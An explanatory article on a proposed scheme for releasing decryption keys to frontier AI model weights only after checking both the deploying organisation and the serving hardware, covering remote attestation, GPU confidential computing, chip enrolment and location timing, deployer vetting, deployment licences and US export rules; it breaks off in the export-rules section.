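# Two-party authentication of deployers and hardware before serving frontier AI models

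## Who and what is checked before a model is served?

Two-party authentication of deployers and hardware is a design for controlling who can run a frontier AI model (one of the most capable models of its day) on machines its developer does not control. The developer encrypts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A separate service, the key broker, holds the decryption key and releases it only after two checks pass. The deployer check verifies the identity of the organisation that wants to serve the model and whether it may serve this model. The hardware check verifies that the serving machines are genuine, approved and running approved software.

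No product or standard goes by this name, but most of the parts exist. *Confidential Inference Systems*, a 2025 design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as cloud companies whose machines can already produce signed reports of the software they have loaded. Some cloud key services can make decryption depend on such a report. Companies have also long verified their customers before selling them sensitive goods. Requiring both the deployer and the hardware to pass checks before anyone can decrypt a frontier model's weights is still a proposal.

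### A national cloud company serves a foreign model

Suppose a US developer agrees to let a national cloud company in an allied country serve its model. The company will run the model in its own data centre, on its own machines, and sell access to ministries, hospitals and firms.

While a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer enforces its own terms. It can close an account, log what customers do, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block non-US nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Thoughtworks' *Sovereign AI addresses the wrong dependency* recounts that Anthropic could comply only by shutting both models off worldwide, and that users lost them overnight. A developer can shut off a model this way only while it controls access to it.

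Once the national cloud company holds an unencrypted copy of the weights, the same controls depend on its promises to serve only approved customers, use only the listed machines, leave the safety filters on, report usage honestly and delete the weights when the agreement ends. The developer can sue over a breach if it learns of one, but winning in court won't bring back a copy that has already reached a third party. Breaches are also hard to detect, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a developer abroad can't tell whether a file has been deleted or hidden. Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes extraction under the ordinary arrangement, where the developer ships the model to the customer's machines, as trivial for the customer and invisible to the developer.

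The institute, an AI safety organisation, built a small demonstration of an alternative with Mithril Security, a startup. An "AI custodian" leases a model to an "AI borrower", who runs it on the borrower's own machines. The custodian wants technical guarantees that the borrower cannot read the weights, that usage reports are trustworthy, and that an off-switch the borrower cannot remove will stop the model. The demonstration ran on ordinary Intel processors, which are too slow for serious use, and its builders acknowledged that they had not yet dealt with some hardware attacks. They imagined the United States leasing advanced models to allied countries this way, which is close to the case above.

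Commercial arrangements have since moved in that direction. OpenAI (2025) announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for the German public sector. It would run on Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the software company SAP that uses Microsoft's Azure technology. The partners planned to launch the service in 2026, and SAP planned to expand Delos Cloud to 4,000 AI chips. The announcement does not specify who would hold the weights or the keys to them.

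France has gone further on the operating side. S3NS, a cloud company majority-owned by the defence group Thales, runs Google's cloud technology on separate infrastructure. Google's staff have no access to it, according to *S3NS & Sovereignty* (Patience, 2026). Google's closed model, Gemini, was not available there in March 2026. S3NS expected to start with open models, whose weights anyone can download, and to add Gemini at an unspecified later date. Patience gives no reason for this order, and commercial or certification delays could explain it. Still, open models are easier to host this way because their developers have no secret weights to protect.

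### Four roles in three settings

The model owner holds the rights to the weights and sets the conditions for their use. The owner is usually the developer, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that it can also be a company that has adapted someone else's model with its own data. The deployer runs the model and offers it to users. The operator has physical and administrative control of the machines. The user sends prompts and reads the answers. One organisation can fill several of these roles, and the threats depend heavily on which ones it combines.

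| Setting | Model owner | Deployer | Operator | User |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own cluster | Developer | Developer | Developer, or the company whose data centre it uses | Developer's customers |
| Large cloud platform that rents out machines | Developer | Developer | Cloud company | Developer's customers |
| Large cloud platform that sells access to the model | Developer | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company's customers and their staff |
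| Customer's premises | Developer | Customer | Customer, sometimes with help from a vendor | Customer's staff |
| The national cloud company | Developer | National cloud company | National cloud company | Ministries, hospitals, firms |

A developer that serves its own model may still depend on an outside compute provider. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) sketches a system in which the company stores its weights encrypted and a small, isolated program decrypts them for the chips that run the model. A key server releases the key only to a machine that has shown it is running the reviewed program. Anthropic called this early research and left the physical security of the data centre to its compute providers. Because the company that owns the model also deploys it, checking the deployer adds little, but checking the hardware still guards against a hacker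 or rogue employee who tries to load the weights on another machine.

A cloud customer can build a product on a model without needing its weights. Kreis Bergstraße, a district in the German state of Hesse, gives its roughly 1,600 employees an assistant named Business GPT for summarising building files and drafting letters. Deutsche Telekom's *Kreis Bergstraße brings AI to field work* (2026) explains that Telekom supplies the assistant and built it on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. OpenAI is the model owner, and Microsoft is the deployer and operator. Telekom controls which officials can open which parts of the assistant, but it doesn't need the weights to build the product or set those permissions. A check that guards the weights therefore applies to Microsoft, and Telekom's permissions are ordinary access control.

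For releasing keys, the relevant deployer is the organisation that runs the model. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines the term more broadly, as any person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional use. Kreis Bergstraße is a deployer under that definition, although it never handles the weights.

An outside customer has the most physical control over the hardware when the model runs on the customer's own premises. NVIDIA, which makes the chips, says that organisations will be able to run Gemini in their own data centres through Google Distributed Cloud, which also comes in versions cut off from outside networks. The hardware protection is marketed mainly as a way to keep the customer's data private, but The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses* adds that it also lets model owners guard against unauthorised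 access or tampering. This is a vendor's claim repeated by the trade press, but it shows that companies already market hardware protection for models in buildings the model's owner does not control.

The national cloud company in the running case combines features of these settings. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026) sorts the "sovereign" clouds of the big US providers into those the provider runs itself with extra controls, those a national partner runs with the provider's technology, and disconnected installations on the customer's site. The national cloud company belongs in the second group. Like any cloud, it has many outside users, but for the model owner it resembles a customer's premises, because the company that wants the key also has physical access to the hardware.

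### Locking the weights, and keeping them locked in use

Encryption turns a file into apparent noise that only someone with the key can turn back. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, while the key that encrypts it can be 32 bytes long. The developer can therefore let the encrypted file travel fairly freely and concentrate on guarding the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that with a well-built key service, nobody needs to know the key. Anyone who wants to decrypt the model needs permission to ask the service to do it.

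A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key uses it to compute a short value from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that value. If anyone later changes the message, verification fails. A valid signature shows who signed the message and that it is unchanged, but not that it is true.

A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. Web browsers rely on certificates to tell a bank's site from an imitation. In the deployer check, the certificate would name a company. In the hardware check, the chip maker certifies a key that belongs to an individual chip. Neither certificate is more reliable than the checks its issuer made before signing.

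None of this protects the weights while the model is running. Inference, the computation that turns a prompt into an answer, needs the decrypted weights. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for the scale and speed of AI models. The developer therefore needs a place on somebody else's machine where it can safely decrypt the weights.

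A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor whose memory the machine's own operating system and administrators should be unable to read. It also blocks debugging tools that would let an administrator watch the program run. It can produce a signed statement of what software it has loaded, which someone elsewhere can verify, a process called remote attestation. The protection must also extend to the accelerators, the separate chips that do most of a model's arithmetic. Some, such as NVIDIA's H100, support this natively. Anthropic wrote in June 2025 that not all accelerators did, and that the features for sharing encrypted memory with them were not yet well established.

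The national cloud company needs to be verified even if a trusted execution environment works perfectly and the company can never read the weights, because hiding the weights does not restrict their use. A genuine machine running exactly the approved software will serve anyone the company connects to it, unless the software limits who may connect. A company that the developer would never have approved could buy the right machines and pass the hardware check. The hardware also needs to be checked, because a well-vetted company can have a compromised server without knowing it.

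### Similar-sounding arrangements

Two-party authentication checks both the company deploying the model and the machines that will run it, because even a perfect check of the company gives no information about the machines. It differs from two-factor login, which asks one person for two proofs that they are the account holder, typically a password and a code from a phone. An employee of the national cloud company might well use two-factor login as one step in the deployer check.

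The two-person rule is meant to stop a single insider by requiring two people to approve one act, as when a bank vault opens only with two officers' keys. Anthropic's sketched system includes something close to this rule. The isolated program accepts only code signed by a secure build server, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code. The key broker checks the national cloud company and its hardware against the model owner's conditions, but neither of them is an approver in the sense of the two-person rule.

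Mutual attestation is the easiest to confuse with the pair of checks, since it uses the same hardware. In an AI service, it means that the user's software verifies a machine before sending a confidential prompt, and the model owner's key service verifies the same machine before releasing the key to the weights. (Engineers also use the term for two machines that verify each other.) A hospital would want this from the national cloud company to keep its patient records private. But even when both verifications succeed, they don't establish which company is running the server or whether the developer gave that company permission.

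### The threats

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls everything outside the trusted execution environment, including the rest of the machine, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. Each party also treats the others as possible attackers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report on securing model weights that defines five levels of security and strongly recommends this kind of hardware protection for the top two, which are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states. The companies' design protects the weights only during inference, so an attacker could bypass it, and both checks in the running case, by stealing an unencrypted backup from the developer's offices.

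Within those limits, the national cloud company's data centre faces five threats.

- Theft of the encrypted files. An intruder copies the locked weights from storage. The copy is useless at first, but the thief can keep it for years and wait for the key to leak or for the encryption to fail. Withdrawing the company's permission does nothing to a file that is already gone.
- Stolen deployer credentials. An outsider tricks an employee, takes over a workstation or finds a leaked access token, and then poses as the company. The model owner's own accounts are an even better target. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, someone who takes over the owner's cloud administrator account finds the encrypted weights, edits the key service's rules and simply grants himself decryption.
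- A dishonest operator. Whoever runs the data centre can open the machines, attach equipment to them and take as long as he likes. This could be company policy, one bribed technician, or a government leaning on the firm. Where a large cloud platform rents machines to the developer, operator and deployer are different companies and one may notice what the other is doing. Here they are the same company.
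- A dishonest deployer. The company leaves the hardware alone and never sees the weights, but sells access to customers whom the contract excludes. The machines can pass every hardware check while it does so.
- A harmful user of an honest deployer. A hospital employee, or someone with that employee's password, asks the model for help with a crime. The company is the one the developer approved and the servers are running the right software, so both checks pass. Only controls on users, prompts and answers can still catch the request.

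## How does a server prove what hardware and software it is running?

When one of the national cloud company's servers requests the key to the weights, the key broker receives only messages over a network, and anyone can write a program that impersonates an approved machine. Remote attestation makes this hard because the chip signs a report on the server's hardware and software with a key that the server's administrators cannot access.

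*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) established the usual vocabulary for this process. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, the verifier judges that evidence, and the relying party uses the verdict to decide what to do. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued the document as an informational description of an architecture, and it does not specify message formats. In one of its examples, which is close to the running case, a manufacturer protects a machine-learning model from the customers who bought its devices.

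For the national cloud company, the server is the attester and the key broker is the relying party. The chip maker, the model owner or an independent service could run the verifier, but the cloud company shouldn't, because it could then approve its own machines.

### From a fused key to a verdict

1. During manufacture, the chip maker fixes a private key in the chip. NVIDIA does this with fuses in the silicon, and says that it never exposes the key to software, firmware or the host machine. The maker also issues a certificate for the matching public key.
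2. When the machine starts, each layer of software measures the next one before running it. A measurement is a cryptographic fingerprint of the loaded code, and changing a single character of the code changes the fingerprint. In the example that Birkholz and colleagues give, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the core of the operating system. No layer may alter the record of itself. Nothing measures the read-only code at the bottom, so the manufacturer has to vouch for it.
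3. The verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it has not used before. The machine must include the nonce in its report, which stops an attacker from replaying a report that the same server signed last month, before he tampered with it.
4. The hardware signs the report. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe how this works with Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which put a whole virtual machine inside a trusted execution environment. (A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software on a physical one.) The processor collects the measurements and attaches a code that shows they came from that processor. A small protected program checks the code and then signs a "quote" that outsiders can verify.
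5. The verifier follows the certificates upwards. The chip's certificate carries the signature of a key belonging to the manufacturer, and the chain ends at a root key that the verifier already stores. The verifier also asks whether the manufacturer has revoked any certificate on the way.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the fingerprints of approved software. An IETF wiki page describes NVIDIA's public service for these values, which covers its GPU drivers and firmware, network switches and network cards. NVIDIA cannot supply the fingerprint of the model owner's own serving program. The owner has to compute that from the version its engineers reviewed.
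7. The verifier signs a verdict, and the relying party applies its own rules to it. The server can collect the verdict and present it like a passport. Alternatively, it can hand its raw evidence to the key broker, which forwards the evidence to the verifier, much as an employer orders a background check.

Secure boot, an older and simpler protection, prevents a chip from loading firmware that its maker has not signed. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) points out that an old firmware version with a known security hole still carries a valid signature. An attacker with access to the host could install that version or change the GPU's security settings. NVIDIA's signed report contains the device's identity, the firmware measurements and the current settings, so a verifier can reject the machine based on any of these.

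The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the machine may have recorded the measurements weeks earlier, when it started. Birkholz and colleagues add that the machine's state can change right after it signs. NVIDIA says the exchange typically happens once, at startup. If an intruder takes over the serving program an hour later without restarting the machine, the key broker will already have released the key, based on evidence that was true when the machine produced it. Repeating the check helps only if something measures the running program again.

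### Why the processor and the graphics chips must both pass

Most large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), while the central processor (CPU) prepares their work and handles the network. Gu and colleagues explain that code and data must be unencrypted in GPU memory before the GPU can work on them. If only the CPU were protected, it would therefore decrypt the weights and send them to a GPU whose memory the operator can read. Protecting only the GPU also fails, because the GPU's report doesn't identify the CPU program that receives the decryption key.

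NVIDIA's scheme needs a CPU that can protect a whole virtual machine, using either Intel's TDX or AMD's equivalent. The virtual machine and the GPU first agree on encryption keys. The virtual machine then encrypts data before placing it in a buffer that both can reach. The operator can also reach the buffer, but sees only encrypted data. The GPU decrypts the data inside a region of its own memory that hardware blocks from outside access. In the example given by Gu and colleagues, this region is about 90% of the GPU's memory.

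RFC 9334 uses the term "composite device" for a machine that a verifier can trust only after appraising every part, such as the CPU and GPU in a server. Vendors combine these appraisals in different ways. NVIDIA's verification service checks the GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements. Intel's service checks the CPU quote itself, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA and embeds NVIDIA's signed result in its own. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel's service issues no result.

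A valid CPU report and a valid GPU report don't show that the two chips are in the same machine, or that the weights will travel from one to the other. An attacker could try to pair a valid CPU report from one server with a valid GPU report from another. In PAL\*M (Chantasantitam et al.), a research prototype built on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100, the virtual machine first obtains a signed token from its GPU and then includes that token in the data covered by the CPU's signature, so changing the token afterwards would invalidate the signature. PAL\*M's threat model excludes physical attacks, such as swapping the GPU.

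NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a reference design for running other companies' models on a customer's premises. In this design, a key broker releases the key only after this combined check.

### What changed between Hopper and Blackwell

A large model doesn't fit on one GPU. NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation B200 has about 178 gibibytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least six B200s, not counting working space. The GPUs constantly exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips, and an operator with physical access could try to read that data.

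Hopper, Blackwell's predecessor, offers little protection for data moving between GPUs. Its ordinary confidential mode covers a single GPU. A second mode, Protected PCIe, covers eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them, and NVIDIA says that attestation measures both the GPUs and the switches. This mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted to gain speed. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attacker could compromise the data on those links. It adds that equipment for decoding NVIDIA's proprietary signals may be hard to obtain. That would hinder a bribed technician more than a government.

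Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts the NVLink connections between them, and NVIDIA now supports confidential computing across up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) also describes a way for Blackwell to encrypt traffic between the CPU and GPU without the shared buffer, provided that the CPU, the GPU and any switch between them all support it. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection across a whole rack of GPUs for the next generation, Vera Rubin.

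Sources disagree about whether NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypt their high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips inside the GPU package. The earlier Hopper GPUs leave this memory unencrypted and rely on blocking outside access. NVIDIA's threat model excludes an attacker who opens the package and probes the wiring. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) tested Hopper GPUs in *Confidential LLM Inference* and wrote that Blackwell fixes both the unencrypted memory and the unprotected links. Tinfoil (2026), a vendor in this field, lists high-bandwidth memory among the parts that stay unencrypted, in an account that covers Blackwell.

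NVIDIA's release notes do mention encrypted traffic to "external video memory" in Blackwell's single-GPU mode. That may refer to cards such as the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips sit outside the GPU package, so Tinfoil could still be right about the B200. Until NVIDIA says otherwise, a model owner should probably assume that the weights are unencrypted in the B200's memory, protected by access controls and a package that is hard to open.

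### Five claims about a server

If the national cloud company's server passes the kind of attestation that manufacturers normally supply, the result confirms only part of the claim that the right company is running the right machine in the right building.

| Claim | Does standard attestation support it? | What the model owner still needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chip is genuine | Yes, through the manufacturer's certificates | Confidence that nobody has extracted a signing key |
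| This particular chip is on an approved list | Only if the verifier holds such a list | Enrolment of each chip |
| The chip runs approved software | Yes, for the software that the machine measured | Reference values for everything that can touch the weights |
| The chip stands in a known place | No | Network timing or physical inspection |
| A known party controls the chip | No | The deployer check |

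A genuine device is not necessarily an approved one. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that may want only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The manufacturer's certificate can't be used to tell these laptops apart, because the manufacturer certifies all of them, whoever owns them. GPU manufacturers' certificates have the same limitation.

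### Enrolling individual chips

Each NVIDIA GPU already has its own identity and certificate, so a list can name approved GPUs individually. NVIDIA says its attestation service collects these identities and certificates. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to make a verifier trust only particular devices. The verifier can store the public key of each approved device and accept no others. Alternatively, the devices' owner can run a certificate service that issues certificates only for those devices, and the verifier can trust that service. The second method scales better to thousands of chips.

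To enrol the national cloud company's servers, someone the model owner trusts might watch them arrive or inspect them once they are in place. Each server answers a fresh challenge, and the inspector records the identities of its CPUs and GPUs, preferably as a set, along with the building they are in. From then on, the verifier rejects any chip that is not on the list and any listed GPU paired with a CPU it was not recorded with. Every repair changes the list, so someone has to approve the replacements, and anyone who can add an entry can admit a machine they choose.

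The main reason for a verifier to keep a list of enrolled chips is to guard against attackers who physically possess a chip. Birkholz and colleagues note that a person holding a device can mount attacks that a remote attacker cannot, which is why an owner might trust machines on its own premises but distrust identical machines elsewhere. If an attacker extracts the signing key from a second-hand chip, a verifier that accepts all genuine chips will accept his forged attestations, but a verifier with a list will reject them unless that chip was enrolled. The list offers much weaker protection against the national cloud company itself, which has the enrolled chips in its own building.

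### Proving where a chip is

A server with an enrolled chip could be moved abroad after an inspection and still have the same key and software. Its network address is poor evidence of its location, because the operator controls the network around it.

Timing gives better evidence, because no signal travels faster than light. If a computer at a known location sends a message and gets the answer after time t, the answering machine is at most r = ½ × t × v away, where v is the signal's speed. In optical fibre, v is about 200,000 km per second, two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, so an answer after 0.79 milliseconds means the machine is within 79 km. Measurements from several such computers give a circle each on the map, and the machine must be where all the circles overlap.

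In June 2026, Alpay and Alpay tested whether message timing could locate rented GPUs, as reported in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026). They first timed messages from a machine in Sofia to 30 fixed points, which located it only to the scale of a continent. This ruled out nine false locations, including New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik. For a rented B200, they instead had 169 stations around the world time their connections to the server, and discarded one station that reported a physically impossible time. The resulting estimate was within 44 km of the claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations tested, although the smallest circle drawn from any single station's timing still had a radius of 79 km. For an older V100, which was farther from the nearest station, the estimate was within 270 km of the claimed site and also ruled out all 11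 false locations.

The operator cannot send answers faster than physics allows, so a quick answer is good evidence that the server is nearby. A slow answer doesn't show that the server is far away, because the operator can delay its answers. By the formula above, each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius. A model owner that wants the server to stay in the capital should require a quick answer to a trusted station nearby and refuse the key without one. Even a quick answer won't distinguish between two buildings in the same city.

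Alpay and Alpay also tried to identify the chip in use on machines that offer the renter no vendor attestation. A GPU contains many small processing units at different distances from its memory, and the resulting pattern of delays works as a fingerprint. On one RTX 5090 under full load, the pattern barely changed across 358 snapshots taken over six hours. A classifier distinguished that chip from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy. The memory layout also differed visibly between the V100, the H200 and the B200, which would expose a provider that bills for one GPU model and supplies another.

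These results are of limited use to the national cloud company because the two fingerprinted chips were different products with different numbers of processing units, whereas a data centre holds thousands of chips of the same model. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that same-model chips differ, and did not test it themselves. Their method also cannot prove that firmware is intact or force an unwilling operator to run the test. They recommend vendor attestation wherever it is available.

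An operator could also use a relay, leaving a small computer at the approved site to answer the timing messages while the GPU works in another country. Alpay and Alpay's measurements don't rule this out. They argue that the fingerprint prevents it because the small computer can't reproduce the enrolled chip's pattern, but the stations timed replies from an open network port, which any computer at the site could send. A full scan of the B200 took about 2.5 seconds, long enough to fetch the result from another continent. To close this gap, the chip itself would have to answer a challenge during the timed exchange. Any time it spent computing the signature would then make it appear farther away.

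None of this shows who controls the machine. A server keeps its key, its software and possibly its address if the company sells it, a government seizes it or an intruder takes over the administrators' accounts. An enrolment record shows only who had the server on the day of the inspection. Birkholz and colleagues say that access decisions may need more information, such as the device user's public key. For the national cloud company, the deployer check has to supply that information.

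### What a valid attestation can leave out

Of the five claims, vendors advertise approved software most, and that claim is only as reliable as the list of things the machine measured. The AI service Venice sells private inference, in which the customer's software encrypts each prompt to a key inside an attested machine. Bednar, who wrote one of the programs customers use to connect to Venice, audited the service in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, testing what its attestations prove.

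A prompt first reaches a gateway, a protected virtual machine operated by a company called Phala. The gateway decrypts the prompt and passes it to an attested router, which sends it on to a GPU server. Bednar verified the chain through the second machine, and the attestations were valid. He also found these gaps:

- The gateway runs a development version of its base software and assembles its own program at startup, partly from stored files. The attestation therefore does not pin down the exact program that ran.
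- Someone may have given the gateway a key for logging in as administrator. The attestation doesn't reveal whether anyone did.
- The settings allow public logs and error messages that could contain fragments of failed requests. The attestation does cover these settings, so a customer who looks will find them, but one who only checks for a valid signature won't.
- The gateway checks the next machine's attestation and records the result. On Venice's route, it doesn't fail closed, meaning that it doesn't refuse to continue when the check fails.
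- The software that runs the model, and the model's weights, are outside the measurements.

Bednar still considers this substantially better evidence than an ordinary provider's promise not to log. He was concerned about the privacy of prompts, but similar gaps would be worse for a model owner, because logged fragments expose only a few requests, while an administrator with access inside the machine that decrypts the weights could copy the whole model. Bednar also points to Andrew Miller's public dashboard, which tests about twenty such services daily, and says Miller's separate report on Venice reached the same conclusion.

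Some of the gaps have known remedies. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a commercial service that starts from a fixed, read-only system image, includes the inference program in the measurements and restricts what else may run. This is the company's own description, not an audit. PAL\*M addresses the missing weights by measuring the model and its inputs and outputs. It includes the results in the signed CPU quote, so a verifier can confirm which model produced an answer.

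Even a complete set of measurements only identifies the software and doesn't show that it is safe. NVIDIA's reference design explicitly excludes flaws in the application from its protection. If the approved serving program has a bug that lets a user read the weights from memory, every server running that program will still pass attestation.

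## How does a deployer prove who it is and that it may serve the model?

The deployer check has three steps. Identity proofing establishes that a company exists, who owns it, and that the applicant may represent it. Authentication establishes that a particular request comes from that company. Authorisation establishes that the company may serve this model, at this site, for this purpose and until this date.

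Success in one step doesn't guarantee success in the others. If a thief steals the national cloud company's signing key, his requests will pass authentication no matter how carefully the developer examined the company. If the company itself requests a newer model than the one it contracted for, the key broker should refuse the request even though the company's identity and signature are valid.

### Identity proofing

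OpenAI already collects much of the necessary evidence from some business customers. According to its *API Organization Verification*, the company asks for an organisation's exact legal name and registered or operating address. It may also ask for a tax or registration number, official business documents and proof that the applicant has authority to complete the process. It may compare the answers with official records and screen the organisation for compliance risks.

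Some products also require a person to show a physical government ID and sometimes take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to use one passport to verify several shell companies.

A developer with only a few hosting partners could check each one more thoroughly than an online form allows. It could get the partner's records directly from the national register, call the board on a number it found independently, and meet the officers who will sign for the partner. The officers could hand over their public keys at that meeting, so that the developer can trace later signatures to people it has met.

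The developer also needs to know who controls the company. Anthropic explained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that companies from restricted countries such as China had kept getting access to its models through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. It therefore extended its ban to any organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. Anthropic reasons that governments can legally compel these companies to share data or help intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer.

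Indirect ownership can be hard to calculate. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singaporean holding company, which owns 60% of the national cloud company. The Chinese company controls the cloud company through the holding company, but multiplying the stakes gives 36%, which is below Anthropic's limit. Anthropic's announcement gives no formula, but the ban would probably cover this chain because it is about control.

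US export rules on chips use a different test, based on where the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. In this example, the ultimate parent is Chinese. If two unrelated Chinese companies each owned 30% of the cloud company directly, it might have no parent, even though Chinese companies would own 60% of it. A developer applying both tests needs to know the whole chain of owners, but a national register may list only the direct shareholders.

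### Authentication

Once the developer has established who the company is, it needs a way to recognise the company's later messages. The company can register a public key and keep the matching private key in a device that signs messages but never releases the key. This is safer than using a password, because anyone who learns a password can use it.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted cybersecurity users access to models with fewer refusals. OpenAI requires individuals in the programme to use a physical security key that meets FIDO2, a standard for secure login. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. When a user registers a security key, OpenAI checks a signed statement of which model of key it is, much as a verifier checks a GPU's certificate. OpenAI currently rejects two models of key made by TrustKey. Organisations join Daybreak through a separate process.

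A hardware key is hard to copy, but an intruder who controls the computer it is plugged into may still be able to use it to sign requests. For rare and important decisions, such as adding a data centre or replacing a lost key, the key broker could require signatures from two named employees of the national cloud company, on separate devices. This two-person rule would stop one bribed or deceived employee, but not a board that orders both employees to sign.

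Servers need their own credentials because they may restart when no employee is present. One option is mutual TLS. In ordinary TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, usually only the website presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, both sides present one, so the key broker and the company's server can verify each other's identity.

*Trustworthy Enrollment of Secure Credentials* (Novak, 2026), an unfinished IETF draft, describes how to keep a server's private key inside a Trusted Platform Module, which is a security chip or its virtual equivalent. The module uses the key on behalf of the program that opens the connection, without exposing the key to that program.

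Novak also covers bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. If a token expires within minutes, a thief has little time to use it. Short lifetimes suit the many server programs that run for only minutes or hours. But a credential can become wrong before it expires. In one of Novak's examples, a running program moves from Germany to France but keeps a credential that gives its country as Germany. A model owner that restricts a model to one country would need to forbid such moves or require a new credential after each one.

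### Authorisation and the deployment licence

OpenAI treats verification as only one part of eligibility, and approval for one product or project doesn't necessarily carry over to another. Under Daybreak, OpenAI approves an organisation for one of two access levels, Blue or Red. For API access, an owner of the organisation's account, not just of the project, must then enable that level for a named project. Each request must also specify the level it uses. One model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval, and requests must come from a network address on an approved list.

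A company that hosts the weights would need a deployment licence, a file of permissions signed by the model owner or another licensing body. The key broker would read the licence before releasing a key. The licence is a proposal, and the fields and figures here are one version that would fit the running case. In the table, a lease is permission to hold the key for a fixed time, after which the company must renew the lease.

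| Field | Example | What the key broker can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence number and issuer | No. 17, issued by the developer | The issuer's signature |
| Licensee | Legal name, country and registration number | Nothing directly; it relies on the issuer's identity proofing |
| Ownership | Ultimate parent and every owner above 10%, on a stated date | Only how old the information is |
| Company keys | Public keys of five officers and of the service that certifies the company's servers | Signatures on requests |
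| Approval rule | Two officers for changes, one server certificate for routine requests | The number and type of signatures |
| Model | Name, version and fingerprint of the encrypted weights | Whether the requested file matches |
| Machines and sites | Enrolled chips in two named buildings | Chip identity through the hardware check; location only roughly |
| Software | Approved measurements of the serving program | The hardware check's result |
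| Purpose and customers | Ministries, hospitals and domestic firms; no resale | Very little without customer controls in the serving program |
| Capacity | At most 64 GPUs at once | The number of current leases |
| Dates | Licence valid for 90 days, with 24-hour leases | A trusted clock |
| Government permits | Number and expiry date of any export licence | The expiry date, or confirmation from the agency |
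| Changes and revocation | Duty to report a sale before it closes; address of the revocation list | The list, but not an unreported sale |

The licence does not need to be secret, because a copy is useless without the company's private keys. To request the model, a server opens a mutual TLS connection to the key broker, which traces the server's certificate to the company key in the licence. The server then signs the key broker's nonce together with the name and version of the requested model. The key broker verifies this signature and the issuer's signature on the licence, then checks that the licence covers the model and is in date, and checks the revocation list.

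A computer can enforce an end date or a file fingerprint exactly, but it can't enforce "hospitals only" unless the serving program can recognise a hospital. The model owner would have to rely on the contract and audits for such terms.

An end date limits how long an error in the other fields can last. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report on outside evaluators who test closed AI models, includes stolen credentials and persistent access among seven categories of security risk. The principles behind its proposed controls include time limits and giving each party only the access it needs. The report covers evaluators, not companies that host a model, but a host could hold access for much longer, so time limits probably matter at least as much for hosts.

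### Vetting a host instead of a user

OpenAI's verification, Daybreak and Anthropic's ownership rule mostly govern who may use a model as an online service. Many of these measures would also work for a company that hosts the weights. These include the checks on company records and ownership, the hardware keys and the separate approval for each model.

The difference is that OpenAI still handles every Daybreak request after approval, so it can block, slow or reroute one that looks dangerous. It can also correct its mistakes. After finding a technical error in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and told their users to apply again.

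A developer can't stop a model from being served as easily when the national cloud company runs it. The developer can tell the key broker to refuse the next lease, but then depends on software in the company's data centre to stop serving the model when the current lease ends.

A developer also needs to examine a host differently from a user. OpenAI mainly needs to know who a Daybreak user is and whether their work is legitimate. With the national cloud company, the developer also needs to know who can enter the server rooms, which contractors repair the machines and whether the company can vet its own customers, since most users would never deal with the developer. The developer would learn little of this from OpenAI's business verification.

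### US export rules, from January 2025 to late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025. The rule was the first US export control on model weights. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, it covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It excluded models with published weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the strongest published one. BIS believed that no model yet met the criteria.

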